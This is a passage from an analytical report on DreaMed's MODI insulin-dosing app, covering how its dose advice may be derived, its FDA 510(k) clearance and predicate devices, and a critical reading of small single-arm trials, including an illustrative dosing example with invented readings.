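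If DreaMed's newer systems still needed 21 days of data but gave advice every two weeks, each calculation would include at least a week of data from the previous dose. The software would have to allow for that or use a shorter period. MODIUS has only two weeks of standard treatment before MODI takes over, so MODI may need less data than its predecessors.

### From a glucose pattern to a dose

According to Syfrah, a website that lists clinical trials, Advisor Pro identifies patterns in a person's glucose and their possible causes. DreaMed hasn't published the rules that connect a pattern to a dose, but the general principle is well known because clinicians use it when they adjust doses by hand. Each injection has its main effect at a particular time of day, so a glucose reading that is too high or too low at that time suggests a problem with that injection's dose.

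*Titration Schedule for Basal and Prandial Insulin*, a table for clinicians, applies this principle to three consecutive days of finger-prick readings. If glucose is high on waking, the clinician changes only the basal dose. If it is high before lunch, the breakfast dose was too small, and if it is high before dinner, the lunch dose was too small. By the same logic, a high reading at bedtime suggests that the dinner dose was too small.

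A CGM lets software check these links against the whole glucose curve. High glucose that stays level all night suggests too little basal insulin, while a steep overnight fall is one sign of overbasalization.

Working out a new dose is harder when several doses are wrong at once, because an error in one can look like an error in the next. One solution is to change one dose at a time, starting with basal insulin, and wait for the result, but this takes longer. Another is to estimate all the doses together from a model of how the person responds to insulin, but the estimates can be wrong if the log is incomplete. DreaMed hasn't disclosed which approach MODI takes.

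### How large the changes are

The best evidence on the size of the changes is *Comparison of Insulin Dose Adjustments Made by Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support Systems* (2022). Nimri, Tirosh, Muller and colleagues compared endo.digital's dose changes with those of 20 physicians, using data from 17 people with type 1 diabetes on multiple daily injections. The software and the physicians didn't differ significantly on whether to raise or lower a dose, but the software's changes were consistently smaller.

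Small changes make sense when the software can adjust the dose again in two weeks, and they are safer when no one checks the advice. But the study measured agreement with doctors, who often disagree among themselves, and a dose within the range of expert opinion can still be wrong for a particular patient. In a survey for the 2018 FDA review, nine specialists from Germany, Israel and Slovenia recommended pump settings for the same 15 young patients, and their answers varied. Advisor Pro's recommendations were generally similar to theirs for basal insulin and carbohydrate ratios but differed on correction factors.

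Both comparisons involved type 1 diabetes and software whose advice went to clinicians. DreaMed may have designed MODI to adjust doses more cautiously because no clinician checks its advice, or more aggressively because people with type 2 diabetes tend to need larger doses.

### Lows, missing data and other drugs

MODI can only lower the next dose, so when glucose falls at night, the CGM's alarm has to wake the patient. How soon MODI lowers the dose after a low is probably the most important detail DreaMed hasn't disclosed. An immediate cut would make the patient safer that same evening, but if MODI changes doses only at scheduled reviews, someone whose basal dose is too high might keep injecting it for days. The daily upload would make an early cut possible, but the protocol doesn't mention one.

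For comparison, the manual table for clinicians lowers a dose by 2 units when readings are between 60 and 80 mg/dL and by 4 units when they are below 60. Fixed cuts are easy to remember, but like fixed increases, they are a smaller share of a larger dose.

A missing log entry may mean that the patient skipped the injection or just didn't record it. If the software treats it as a skipped dose, it may attribute a high morning glucose reading to the missed injection and leave the dose unchanged. If it assumes that the patient injected as planned, it may raise a dose that the patient isn't taking. The safest response to a poor record is to give no new advice and ask for better data. MODI presumably does this when the data fall below some minimum.

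Even a complete log leaves out things that affect glucose. The FDA's 2021 summary warns that Advisor Pro analyzes only the history of insulin dosing and assumes everything else stays stable. If a patient starts semaglutide and glucose falls, the algorithm cannot account for the new drug. The summary therefore advises against using Advisor Pro in patients who are changing the dose of another glucose-lowering drug, or who have changed their type of insulin in the past 21 days.

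MODIUS has similar conditions. Participants must have been on stable doses of their other diabetes drugs for four weeks and cannot have recently taken steroid tablets or injections, which can raise glucose sharply within hours. These conditions suggest that MODI also doesn't account for changes in other drugs, which matters because many people who inject insulin for type 2 diabetes are also increasing their dose of a GLP-1 drug.

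Travel can also cause errors. When mealtime doses depend on the time of day, the software could record a traveler's breakfast as a meal eaten in the middle of the night. The FDA's rules for the older products give a change of time zone as an example of a limitation that the instructions must cover.

### Written rules or machine learning

DreaMed describes its technology as artificial intelligence, a term that covers very different kinds of dosing software. The 2020 review *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* includes rules written by experts, mathematical models of how the body handles glucose, programs that look for similar past cases, and models fitted to data. It also describes "run-to-run" methods, which compare the result of each day or meal with the target and adjust the settings for the next one, much as a patient does with a sheet of paper.

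Drug Discovery News described Advisor Pro as using "event-driven adaptive learning" to tailor itself more closely to each individual. This may only mean that the software estimates how strongly each person responds to insulin from their data, so its advice changes as the data change while the program stays the same. The description doesn't establish that DreaMed trained the algorithm on thousands of patients, or that the algorithm keeps rewriting itself.

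The March release says MODI has "a foundation of evidence-based titration", which sounds more like rules taken from clinical guidelines. The FDA's summaries of the older products describe them as algorithmic software and mention no training data. MODI seems most likely to rely mainly on expert rules, perhaps combined with a model of the individual patient, but none of these documents confirms this.

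There is better evidence that endo.digital's older algorithm stayed fixed after release and didn't change as patients used it. When DreaMed wanted to add the Fixed Meal and Meal Estimation plans in 2023, it submitted a new 510(k), which the FDA cleared 28 days later. The FDA found in its *Special 510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* that the change left the underlying technology as it was. The filing lists the injection algorithm as version 02.05.xx, with the last digits presumably left open for minor fixes.

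MODI also probably changes only when DreaMed releases a new version. The FDA can agree in advance to certain future changes, which a company may then make without a new submission. It is unclear whether MODI's clearance includes such an agreement. If it does, the version patients use in 2028 could give different advice from the one DreaMed tested.

### The invented patient through one cycle

The following example shows one way to work out a dose from two weeks of data. It applies the American Diabetes Association's published rules, not MODI's actual rule, to made-up readings.

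The patient has reached 20 units of basal insulin, which she injects at bedtime, and takes no mealtime insulin. Her goal on waking is 80 to 130 mg/dL. Her last 14 nights look like this, in mg/dL:

| Nights | Diary | Bedtime | Lowest overnight | On waking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ordinary nights | 20 units | 160 to 182 | 143 to 155 | 154 to 166 (average 160) |
| Night 6 | 20 units, long walk, no dinner | 118 | 62 | 104 |
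| Night 9 | No injection logged | 172 | 165 | 192 |

Night 9 can't be used to judge how well 20 units works, because she either skipped the injection or forgot to log it. Leaving it out makes little difference here. If entries were missing for four of the 14 nights, the right response would be to ask her about them before changing anything.

On the 12 ordinary nights, she wakes with her glucose 30 mg/dL above the top of her goal. It falls only slightly between bedtime and morning, so it is high all night, which suggests too little basal insulin and supports a higher dose. Dinner may contribute, since her glucose is already about 170 mg/dL at bedtime, but there is no steep overnight fall to suggest that basal insulin is compensating for dinner.

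The low on night 6 is a reason for caution. In this example, her glucose fell over three hours, which looks more like a real low than the sudden drop and quick recovery that lying on the sensor can cause. Her Diary entries may explain it. She took a long walk, which makes the body more sensitive to insulin for hours, and then ate no dinner. The Association's cut of 10% to 20% is for lows without a clear cause, so the dose doesn't have to come down.

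But she may well skip dinner again, so the increase should allow for another such night. Going from 10 to 40 units would lower this patient's fasting glucose from 180 to 120 mg/dL, or 2 mg/dL per unit. With 4 more units, a repeat of night 6 would take her glucose down to about 54, the edge of clinically significant hypoglycemia, compared with about 58 with 2 more. The cautious choice is 22 units, which should lower her fasting glucose on ordinary mornings to about 156.

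If she had logged her injections but not the walk or the missed dinner, the sensor curve would be the same, but nothing would explain the low. The Association's rule would then cut her dose to between 16 and 18 units instead of raising it, and her morning glucose would rise to between 164 and 168. MODIUS participants record meals and activities, but it isn't public whether MODI uses these records to explain a low.

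The app recommends 22 units, but the patient remembers waking with a glucose of 62 mg/dL, so she stays on 20 and logs that dose. Two weeks later, her morning glucose still averages 160 mg/dL. If the software starts from the dose in her log, it recommends 22 units again. If it starts from its own last recommendation, it treats 22 units as too little and recommends 24. If she follows that recommendation, her dose rises by 4 units in one night, a step that the previous calculation had ruled out.

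## What the FDA reviewed and what clearance means

To get MODI cleared, DreaMed had to name an earlier device, the predicate, and show that MODI is as safe and effective, but it didn't have to prove that the app lowers HbA1c. How much a doctor can conclude from the clearance depends on the predicate and on the evidence DreaMed submitted, and press coverage includes neither.

### The test of substantial equivalence

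The route takes its name from section 510(k) of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA reviewers work through four main questions:

1. Is the predicate legally on the market?
2. Does the new device have the same intended use?
3. Does it work in the same way? If not, do the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness?
4. Where the two devices differ, do the data show that the new one is as safe and effective as the predicate?

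If the intended use differs, or the technology raises a different kind of safety question, the FDA finds the device not substantially equivalent and the company has to use another review pathway.

DreaMed's 2021 clearance shows how much a device can differ from its predicate. The predicate was a version of Advisor Pro for people with type 1 diabetes who use pumps. The new version also covered people who inject insulin, including those with type 2 diabetes, and added a bolus calculator. In its comparison table, the FDA still entered "Same" for intended use, presumably because both versions help professionals adjust insulin. In its own summary, published with the clearance letter from the FDA (2021), DreaMed cited a risk analysis, a survey of experts and usability tests as evidence that the new patients raised no new safety issues, and the FDA agreed.

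### De Novo, and approval of high-risk devices and drugs

US law automatically puts a new kind of device in the highest-risk class, even if it is fairly harmless. The De Novo route lets a company ask the FDA to move the device to a lower class. If the FDA agrees, it writes a regulation for that type of device, and later products can use the first one as a predicate.

| Route | What it is for | What the company has to show |
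|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Devices with a predicate | The device is as safe and effective as the predicate |
| De Novo | New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device | The FDA's controls give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | The device's own evidence, usually including clinical trials, gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
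| Drug approval | New drugs | Adequate and well-controlled trials show that the drug works, and its benefits outweigh its risks |

The FDA authorized 86 AI devices from April to June 2026, 84 through the 510(k) route and two through De Novo, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). The median traditional 510(k) took 170.5 days from receipt to decision, while the two De Novos took 328 and 485 days. A company with a plausible predicate therefore has a strong reason to use the 510(k) route.

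A 510(k) clearance doesn't always mean that a device is low-risk. The FDA used the same route for Insulet's SmartAdjust, which controls an insulin pump automatically.

### What clearance establishes

MODI's clearance means the FDA judged it at least as safe and effective as its predicate for adults with type 2 diabetes who inject basal insulin. Clearance doesn't show that people who use MODI control their glucose better than people who don't, or that the app works better than a clinic nurse or written instructions. Showing either would require trials with a comparison group.

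Dosing software arguably needs less evidence than a new drug. Insulin's effects are well known, and if an app recommends 22 units, a doctor might have chosen the same dose. A large trial of every new version would also take so long that the software would be out of date by the end. But insulin's safety depends on the dose, so existing evidence about the drug only partly justifies requiring less evidence for the software.

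In a 2021 letter, the FDA reminded DreaMed of a regulation on "misbranding by reference to premarket notification", which forbids a company to suggest that a 510(k) amounts to official approval. The correct term for MODI is therefore "FDA-cleared" rather than "FDA-approved". The agency also told DreaMed that an equivalence decision doesn't certify that the device meets other federal requirements, such as those on manufacturing and labeling.

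Companies must also report adverse events after clearance. By June 2026, the FDA's *TPLC* database listed one adverse event report for software that calculates insulin doses from CGM data, covering two episodes of hypoglycemia. It also listed two recalls, both in 2025. One report is too few to estimate how often this software causes hypoglycemia. Events may also go unreported because people don't suspect the software, as when someone wakes up with low blood sugar and blames a small dinner.

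### MODI's own file

The Jerusalem Post and Pennic don't give MODI's 510(k) number. No FDA entry or decision summary for MODI had been found by early December 2026, though the agency's 510(k) database may already have one.

| Item | What is known about MODI |
|---|---|
| 510(k) number | Not found, but it probably begins with K25 or K26 |
| Regulation | Probably 21 CFR 862.1358, insulin therapy adjustment devices |
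| Product code | Probably QRX |
| Predicate | Not found |
| Decision summary | Not found |

DreaMed probably submitted MODI to the FDA in late 2025 or the first half of 2026, since DreaMed Diabetes (2026) still called it investigational in March and the company's 2021 review took 215 days. The first two digits of a 510(k) number give the year of submission. The FDA may have made its decision more than a few days before the announcement. DreaMed announced its July 2019 clearance 60 days later, in *New FDA Clearance Paves The Way to Optimization of Insulin Pump Therapy* (2019).

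The FDA uses product codes to group similar devices within a regulation. DreaMed's older software has the code QCC, which covers calculators that help healthcare professionals adjust pump settings, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K232722*. Another code, QRX, covers software that suggests insulin doses based on CGM values. Its definition doesn't mention professionals, so it fits MODI better. The FDA gave QRX to Smart Basal, an app from the sensor maker Dexcom that recommends basal doses to patients.

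Smart Basal and the BlueStar calculator are also plausible predicates for MODI. Innolitics lists the BlueStar calculator as cleared in August 2023 to help patients work out mealtime doses. DreaMed's own endo.digital is a less natural choice, because DreaMed would have had to argue that advising a patient is the same intended use as advising a doctor. Smart Basal and BlueStar already advised patients, and the main differences would be that MODI covers both kinds of insulin and needs no setup by a clinician.

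A decision summary for MODI should answer most of these questions:

- Which device was the predicate?
- Which insulins and which CGMs can patients use with MODI?
- How many days of readings does MODI need before it recommends a dose?
- What is the highest dose it will recommend?
- How many people followed its advice in the studies DreaMed submitted, and did a clinician check the doses first?
- Did DreaMed change the algorithm after those studies?
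- Which patients should not use it?

The FDA's summary for Smart Basal, which Innolitics' *Dexcom Smart Basal* reproduces, covers nearly all of this. It names the only insulin patients may use and gives the algorithm's maximum dose, 1 unit per kilogram. It also describes changes Dexcom made to the algorithm after its trial and tested only by simulation. The summary doesn't include the dosing formula, and one for MODI probably wouldn't either.

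The database entry would also show whether the FDA agreed in advance to future changes in MODI's algorithm. For DreaMed's 2021 clearance, the FDA entered "No" in that field. DreaMed probably filed a public summary for MODI, as it did in 2021 and 2023. If it didn't, it would have had to promise to send its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks in writing.

### DreaMed's earlier software

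Before MODI, the FDA had authorized five versions of DreaMed's software for clinics. Each version after the first used the previous one as its predicate.

| Decision | What was new | Evidence in the public summary |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2018, De Novo DEN170043 | Advisor Pro, for people aged 6 to 64 with type 1 diabetes, a pump and a CGM | Survey of nine experts, and a trial with 13 young patients |
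| 18 July 2019, K191370 | Finger-prick readings alone were enough | Survey of 17 experts |
| 28 August 2020, K201476 | People aged 65 and over | Written assessment, no new trial |
| 28 September 2021, K210561 | Injections, type 2 diabetes above age 10, bolus calculator | Survey of 36 experts |
| 3 October 2023, K232722 | endo.digital, with direct data upload and two new mealtime plans | Software tests, no clinical data |

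In these summaries, only six patients followed the software's advice, all in the 2018 trial at a children's hospital in Israel. They received two rounds of dose changes from Advisor Pro, while seven others received theirs from an expert physician. Time in range rose in the Advisor Pro group, and the share of readings below 70 mg/dL fell compared with the control group. According to its summary on Innolitics, the FDA concluded that the studies were too small, short and limited in design to show better glucose control. It granted the De Novo request anyway, because the software could save clinicians time and let them adjust pump settings more often.

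So the first device in this chain had no proven advantage in glucose control, and the later clearances didn't require DreaMed to show one. In 2020, for example, the FDA removed the upper age limit on the basis of what Innolitics lists as a "clinical impact assessment", although older people are at higher risk from low blood sugar. The assessment may have been sound, but it isn't public.

The 2021 version also allowed people to take other glucose-lowering drugs at a stable dose. Until then, the software was not for people who took any such drug, which would have ruled out most people with type 2 diabetes.

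### What changed with MODI

The indications for endo.digital, which Innolitics' *endo.digital Platform* reproduces, make the contrast with MODI clear.

| | endo.digital (2023) | MODI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the advice | A healthcare professional, who can accept, change or reject it | The patient |
| Initial setup | A healthcare provider must do it | No clinician has to do it |
| Type of diabetes | Type 1 above age 6, type 2 above age 10 | Type 2, age 18 and over |
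| Insulin delivery | Pump or injections | Injections that include basal insulin |
| Glucose data | CGM, finger pricks or both | CGM |

MODI is for a narrower group of people, but it does more without supervision. The FDA's reasons aren't public. The group may be narrower because adults with type 2 diabetes are less prone to severe lows than people with type 1, and a CGM can warn them when a dose was too high.

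The setup requirement puts a clinician's judgment into the treatment before the first recommendation. With Smart Basal, for example, the clinician enters a starting dose and a maximum dose, and the patient then gets daily advice. A doctor who knows that a patient is 82, lives alone and has weak kidneys can set a low maximum. With MODI, the software has to set any such limit itself, and it isn't public whether it collects information on age, kidney disease or living alone.

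The bigger change is that nobody reviews the advice. In the 2021 summary, the FDA said that the algorithm should not send recommendations to patients before a professional "who considers the entire clinical status of the patient" had approved them. In 2018, the agency had relied on that review when it weighed the risks of Advisor Pro. It listed several protections against a bad recommendation:

- The advice went to a professional, who could reject it as unsafe.
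- The software limited its changes and could filter out invalid data.
- The patient's CGM would show the effect of a poor setting.
- The labeling explained when not to use the software.

MODI can keep all of these except the professional's review. The FDA must have accepted something in place of that review, perhaps tighter limits on dose changes or data from people who followed the advice unsupervised. The most important thing a decision summary could reveal is what the FDA accepted.

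### The special controls

When the FDA granted the De Novo request in 2018, it created regulation 21 CFR 862.1358 for software that recommends insulin adjustments. The regulation's special controls, which every device of this type must meet, do not require a clinician to review the advice. That requirement came from the conditions of use for DreaMed's products, so the FDA could apply the same regulation to BlueStar and Smart Basal, which advise patients.

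If MODI falls under this regulation, all the special controls apply to it. Some are harder to meet without a clinician.

| Special control | What it involves when patients get the advice directly |
|---|---|
| Describe the data the software needs and how it generates recommendations | The same, but no clinician will notice that half the injections are missing from the log |
| Provide robust data on clinical validity | The data should cover advice that patients follow without review |
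| Justify the accuracy required of CGMs and other data sources | The same |
| Keep data transmission secure and reliable | Corrupted data could reach the patient as a wrong dose |
| Show that users understand the recommendations | The users are patients, some with poor eyesight or little experience with insulin |
| Limit dosing errors and the harm they cause | The company can't count on a professional to catch them |
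| Stay out of automated insulin dosing | MODI meets this because the patient injects each dose |
| List compatible insulins and devices, inputs, outputs and limitations in the labeling | Patients need to understand the limitations well enough to act on them |

The regulation doesn't define "robust" or set a minimum number of patients. For Dexcom's Smart Basal, a likely competitor to DreaMed's app, the FDA accepted a study of 14 people in which clinicians checked every dose before passing it on. Those patients were not yet using the app's interface, so Dexcom tested separately whether people could use the system safely. The FDA may have asked DreaMed for more evidence, since mealtime insulin is harder to adjust and MODI needs no setup by a clinician, but the regulation alone doesn't guarantee that it did.

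### Comparing the software with 17 experts

The FDA cleared the 2019 version of Advisor Pro after DreaMed compared its recommendations with those of diabetes specialists to show that the software could work from finger-prick readings alone. According to the FDA summary on Innolitics, 17 physicians from 11 countries each received anonymized files on the same 15 people with type 1 diabetes who used pumps. The files contained three weeks of finger-prick and pump data, along with details such as age, weight, HbA1c and current pump settings. Each physician wrote down what they would change.

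The main measure was whether two sets of recommendations agreed on the direction of a change. DreaMed compared how often the 17 experts agreed with each other, across all 136 pairs, with how often the software agreed with each expert. The software agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other on all three settings it adjusts: basal rate, carbohydrate ratio and correction factor.

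Suppose, for example, that ten of 17 experts would raise a patient's basal dose, four would leave it alone and three would lower it. The ten form 45 agreeing pairs, the four form six and the three form three, so 54 of the 136 possible pairs agree, or 40%.

| Software's recommendation | Experts who agree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the dose | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| Leave it alone | 4 of 17 | 24% |
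| Lower it | 3 of 17 | 18% |

If the software recommends the most popular answer, it agrees with the experts more often than they agree with each other, even though seven of the 17 think that answer is wrong. Software that always gives the most popular answer will do at least as well as the average pair of experts, however the votes split. The more the experts disagree with each other, the less often the software has to agree with them to match their level of agreement.

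A result like DreaMed's is still useful, especially to a clinic without an endocrinologist, because it suggests that the software interprets glucose patterns much as specialists do and doesn't often recommend raising a dose that most of them would lower. The comparison is also quick and exposes no patient to a bad dose.

But agreement on direction doesn't measure the size of the dose change. If an expert would raise a dose from 20 to 22 units and the software would raise it to 40, they count as agreeing. DreaMed's later comparison with 20 physicians did include the size of changes, but only in type 1 diabetes.

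An average can also hide a dangerous error. If the votes in the example were the same for all 15 patients, recommending a higher dose for 14 and a lower dose for one would reduce the software's average agreement only from 59% to 56%, still far above the experts' 40%. Fifteen patients are too few to rule out uncommon errors. Even if the software made no dangerous recommendations for them, the true rate could be as high as 18% of patients, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

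Nobody in the study followed the recommendations, so it couldn't show whether they would improve glucose. Specialists can also share a mistake, such as raising doses too timidly, and software that agrees with them will repeat it.

For MODI, the 2021 survey is more relevant because it included 15 people with type 2 diabetes on multiple daily injections, alongside 17 with type 1. It used the same measure, agreement on the direction of change. DreaMed concluded that the software's advice was similar to that of professionals at leading centers. The 17 people with type 1 diabetes may be the same ones as in the later comparison with 20 physicians, so the two results may not be independent. DreaMed's summary doesn't mention people on basal insulin alone, who may make up most of MODI's potential users.

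Agreement with experts is a better test of software that advises clinicians than of software that advises patients. A clinician is likely to check a recommendation to go from 20 to 40 units, but a patient who started insulin a month ago may not know that this is a dangerous jump.

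## What the trials of MODI have shown

DreaMed has reported results from two small studies in which people with diabetes received the software's dose advice directly. A third study, MODIUS, was still recruiting in the summer of 2026. All three are single-arm trials, so none compares MODI with ordinary care.

| Study | Participants | Time on the software's advice | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ljubljana | 45 people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes | 10 weeks | Presented in March 2026 |
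| Type 1 study | 16 young adults with type 1 diabetes | 12 weeks | Published in February 2026 |
| MODIUS | 102 planned, type 1 or type 2 | 13 weeks | Recruiting in June 2026 |

DreaMed sponsors MODIUS. It also announced the Ljubljana study, in a release that names no funder. The abstract of the type 1 study names no funder either, but DreaMed's chief executive, Eran Atlas, is an author of that study.

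### The Ljubljana study

Andrej Janež, who heads the diabetes department at University Medical Centre Ljubljana in Slovenia, led the study and presented it in Barcelona in March 2026. DreaMed's release gives the main results but not the number of participants. Close Concerns, which covered the talk, reports that there were 45: 15 with type 1 diabetes on multiple daily injections (MDI), 15 with type 2 on MDI, and 15 with type 2 on basal insulin alone. Only 30 had type 2 diabetes, the type for which the FDA later cleared MODI.

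After a run-in of two to four weeks, participants received dose recommendations every week for ten weeks. One week is therefore a better guess for MODI's usual interval than the two weeks in the type 1 study. With weekly changes, the invented patient from the earlier sections would go from 10 to 40 units in 8 to 15 weeks, depending on the size of the steps. The app could also give daily recommendations "when needed". That may mean it can lower a dose soon after an episode of low blood sugar, but the triggers for daily recommendations aren't public.

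The table shows the share of sensor readings in each range, before and after the ten weeks.

| Glucose | All 45 | Basal insulin only (15) | MDI, either type (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 3.7% to 2.7% | 3.8% to 1.5% | 3.7% to 3.2% |
| Below 54 mg/dL | 0.5% to 0.4% | 0.8% to 0.3% | No change |
| Above 250 mg/dL | 5.3% to 4.6% | 2.4% to 2.9% | 6.8% to 5.5% |

For the whole group, time with glucose below 70 mg/dL fell from about 53 minutes a day to 39. Most of that improvement came from the people on basal insulin alone, who also spent slightly more time above 250 mg/dL. Both changes would be expected if the app had mostly lowered their doses, but the public accounts don't include the doses.

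These 15 people spent little time with very high glucose and were close to the usual 4% limit for time below 70 mg/dL, so they weren't typical of patients whose basal dose is too small. Their results suggest that MODI can reduce lows in people whose glucose is already fairly well controlled, but provide much less evidence about the more common problem of a dose that stays too low for years.

With 15 people, one unusual participant can also change the average a lot. If one participant spent 20% of the run-in below 70 mg/dL and no time there afterwards, that alone would lower the group's average by 1.3 points, more than half of the 2.3-point fall.

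Average HbA1c across the study fell by 0.38 percentage points. The change depended heavily on where people started:

| Starting HbA1c | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| 7% to 8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| 8% or above | 8.8% | 7.9% |

DreaMed reports a fall of 0.88 points in the highest group. The size of that group isn't public, but it included at most about half of the participants, because a larger group would have lowered the overall average further.

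An HbA1c test after ten weeks still partly reflects glucose levels from before patients started using MODI. If the app did lower glucose, its full effect on HbA1c may have been larger than the study recorded.

Time in range rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 108 minutes a day, among the 21 people who started below 70%. The other 24 had already reached the usual goal of 70%. Neither account gives the change for those 24 or for the whole group.

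Close Concerns also reports an average of 0.5 "severe hypoglycemia" events a week, with no change during the study. These were more likely periods of sensor readings below 54 mg/dL than episodes in which a participant needed someone's help, which is the usual meaning of "severe". If the figure is per person, the usual meaning would imply that the 45 participants together needed help about 22 times a week.

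### How closely people followed the advice

Close Concerns describes adherence as generally high, which fits the people on basal insulin alone, fewer than 20% of whom overrode more than a fifth of the app's recommendations. Among those on MDI, however, about two-thirds overrode at least a fifth, so the MDI results reflect the patients' own judgment as well as the app's advice.

The logs look worse, with only about 10% of the basal-only group and 16% of the MDI group recording at least 70% of their doses, which would be six or seven people out of 45. It's unclear how the researchers counted overrides if so many injections went unrecorded. Close Concerns may have reversed one of the figures, or the app may have asked people to accept or reject each plan separately.

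If the figures are right, MODI worked from incomplete logs for most of the study. If so, the results would be somewhat reassuring about missing entries, since time with low blood sugar didn't rise overall. But they would also suggest that ordinary patients, with no study team to remind them, will log even less.

### Whether this is the registered 45-person trial

The Ljubljana study may be a version of NCT06966427, the trial in which the software receives the time and amount of each injection in one group and only the time in the other. Syfrah (2025) lists the device in NCT06966427 as "endo.digital (Modi algorithm)", so that trial tests MODI's algorithm.

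| | Registered trial | Ljubljana study as presented |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Up to 45, in three groups of 15 | 45, in three equal groups |
| Run-in | Two to four weeks | Two to four weeks |
| Time on the advice | Six weeks | Ten weeks |
| Arms | Two, randomized | One |
| Sites | Ljubljana and Petah Tikva | Ljubljana |

This is probably the same trial with a changed plan, because the groups and run-in match. The main results in the talk also match the registered measures, which the trial-listing site MedPath gives as time below 54 mg/dL, events below 54 mg/dL and time above 250 mg/dL. An event is at least 15 minutes below 54 mg/dL, which is probably what the talk called severe hypoglycemia. The match isn't certain, because neither DreaMed's release nor Close Concerns' report gives a registration number.

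If the study is the registered trial, the Ljubljana site enrolled all 45 participants, and the study covers the whole trial rather than only its Slovenian part. The Israeli site had not started recruiting when the registration was last updated, in May 2025.

The missing second arm matters more. If the researchers randomized people and then combined the two arms, the software had no data on how much insulin about half of the participants injected. Comparing the arms could help show whether MODI needs that information, though with 22 or 23 people in each, the comparison would detect only a large difference. The longer treatment period would also depart from the registered plan, and it's unclear whether the researchers decided on it before seeing any results.

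### The study in type 1 diabetes

The 16 people in the type 1 study by Nimri and colleagues were 25 years old on average and had a four-week run-in before the software's advice began.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median HbA1c | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 0.9% | 1.12% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 14.3% | 12.3% |

Time in range rose by 3.5 percentage points, or 50 minutes a day, but the evidence for a rise is weak. The reported P value is 0.039, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. A standard 95% confidence interval calculated from the 3.5-point rise and this standard deviation runs from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 7.4, so it includes no change. The reported P value may come from a different statistical test.

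Average time below 54 mg/dL rose by about a quarter, from 13 minutes a day to 16, just past the recommended limit of 1% of the day, though the abstract describes it as unchanged. The rise wasn't statistically significant and may well be chance. But a study of 16 people is too small to reliably detect an increase of that size, so the result is poor evidence that the advice left low glucose unchanged.

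All 16 participants completed the study, and none had a severe adverse event. The approach therefore looks workable for young adults who already manage their diabetes with a sensor and several injections a day, but the study provides little evidence about how it would work for a 70-year-old with type 2 diabetes who injects only basal insulin.

### Why people who start high tend to improve

In its release, DreaMed emphasizes people who began with a high HbA1c or a low time in range. These people would probably improve somewhat even without MODI, because of regression to the mean.

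A person's HbA1c varies from one test to the next. Illness, a holiday or a bad month can raise it, and laboratory measurements vary a little. A group selected for high results will include some people whose results were unusually high for them, and most of those people will be closer to their normal level at the next test.

The size of the effect depends on how closely two tests of the same people agree:

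expected second result = group average + r × (first result − group average)

Here r is the correlation between the two tests, which is 1 if everyone keeps their exact place in the group. Suppose the group average is 7.6% and r is 0.8. People who first test at 8.8% would average 7.6 + 0.8 × 1.2, or 8.56%, on the second test. That is a fall of 0.24 points without any treatment, about a quarter of the fall DreaMed reported for its highest group. If r were 0.6, the fall would be 0.48 points, more than half of the reported fall.

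The same formula predicts that low starting values will rise. In Ljubljana, the values of people who began below 7% rose by only 0.1 points. Regression to the mean could explain this, but so could the app lowering their doses to prevent hypoglycemia.

Regression to the mean within subgroups can't explain why the average of all 45 people fell by 0.38 points, because the rises and falls would cancel out. The whole-group figure is therefore better evidence than the larger 0.88. Some of the 0.38-point fall could still be regression if people joined the study because their diabetes had recently been going badly.

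The 7.5-point rise in time in range needs the same caution, because the 21 people in that subgroup were selected for their low time in range at the start. If time in range had fallen by an average of 6.6 points in the other 24, the study as a whole would have shown no change. That is unlikely, since average HbA1c fell, but the average change in time in range for all 45 would remove the doubt.

### What a sensor does without the app

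Wearing a CGM can lower a person's glucose even if nobody gives them new doses. FreeDM2, the British trial described earlier, measures this effect well because the researchers randomly assigned 303 people to a sensor or to finger pricks. *Continuous glucose monitoring versus self-monitoring of blood glucose* (Wilmot, Moore and colleagues, 2026), published in April, gives the full results, with 16-week averages that differ slightly from those presented in Barcelona. Abbott, which makes the sensor, funded the trial (HealthDay, *Continuous glucose monitoring improves blood glucose control in type 2 diabetes*, 2026).

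An older randomized trial, MOBILE, made a similar comparison in 175 people on basal insulin in primary care. Its results appear in *2023 UPDATE* (2023), a Portuguese and Brazilian treatment guideline. The table shows both trials alongside the group in Ljubljana that started at 8% or above.

| Group | HbA1c at the start | HbA1c later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ljubljana, sensor and MODI, 10 weeks | 8.8% | 7.9% | −0.9 |
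| FreeDM2, sensor, 16 weeks | 8.8% | 8.0% | −0.8 |
| FreeDM2, finger pricks, 16 weeks | 8.8% | 8.7% | −0.1 |
| MOBILE, sensor, 8 months | 9.1% | 8.0% | −1.1 |
| MOBILE, finger pricks, 8 months | 9.0% | 8.4% | −0.6 |

People in FreeDM2 who wore a sensor started at the same HbA1c as the Ljubljana group and ended almost as low. They used no dosing software and took no more insulin than the finger-prick group. A sensor alone might therefore produce a result close to DreaMed's best-looking one.

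In FreeDM2, the finger-prick group barely improved during the first 16 weeks, when clinicians left people to adjust their own insulin. In MOBILE, the finger-prick group improved by 0.6 points, probably because clinicians saw them often and could change their treatment. A single-arm trial can't separate the benefit of this extra attention from the effect of the app.

The comparison with Ljubljana is limited because some people in that group may have had type 1 diabetes and the study was shorter, so MODI may have worked faster than a sensor would. The sensor also seems to do less for people on MDI. According to *The use of technology in type 2 diabetes and prediabetes*, a review, DIAMOND was a randomized trial of people with type 2 on MDI in which a sensor lowered HbA1c by 0.3 points more than finger pricks did. In another such trial, REPLACE, the sensor made no difference to HbA1c, though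 people had fewer lows.

It also matters whether participants were new to the sensor. Those in the type 1 study already used one to manage their diabetes, so the novelty of seeing their glucose probably explains little of their improvement. The public accounts don't include prior sensor use for the participants in Ljubljana.

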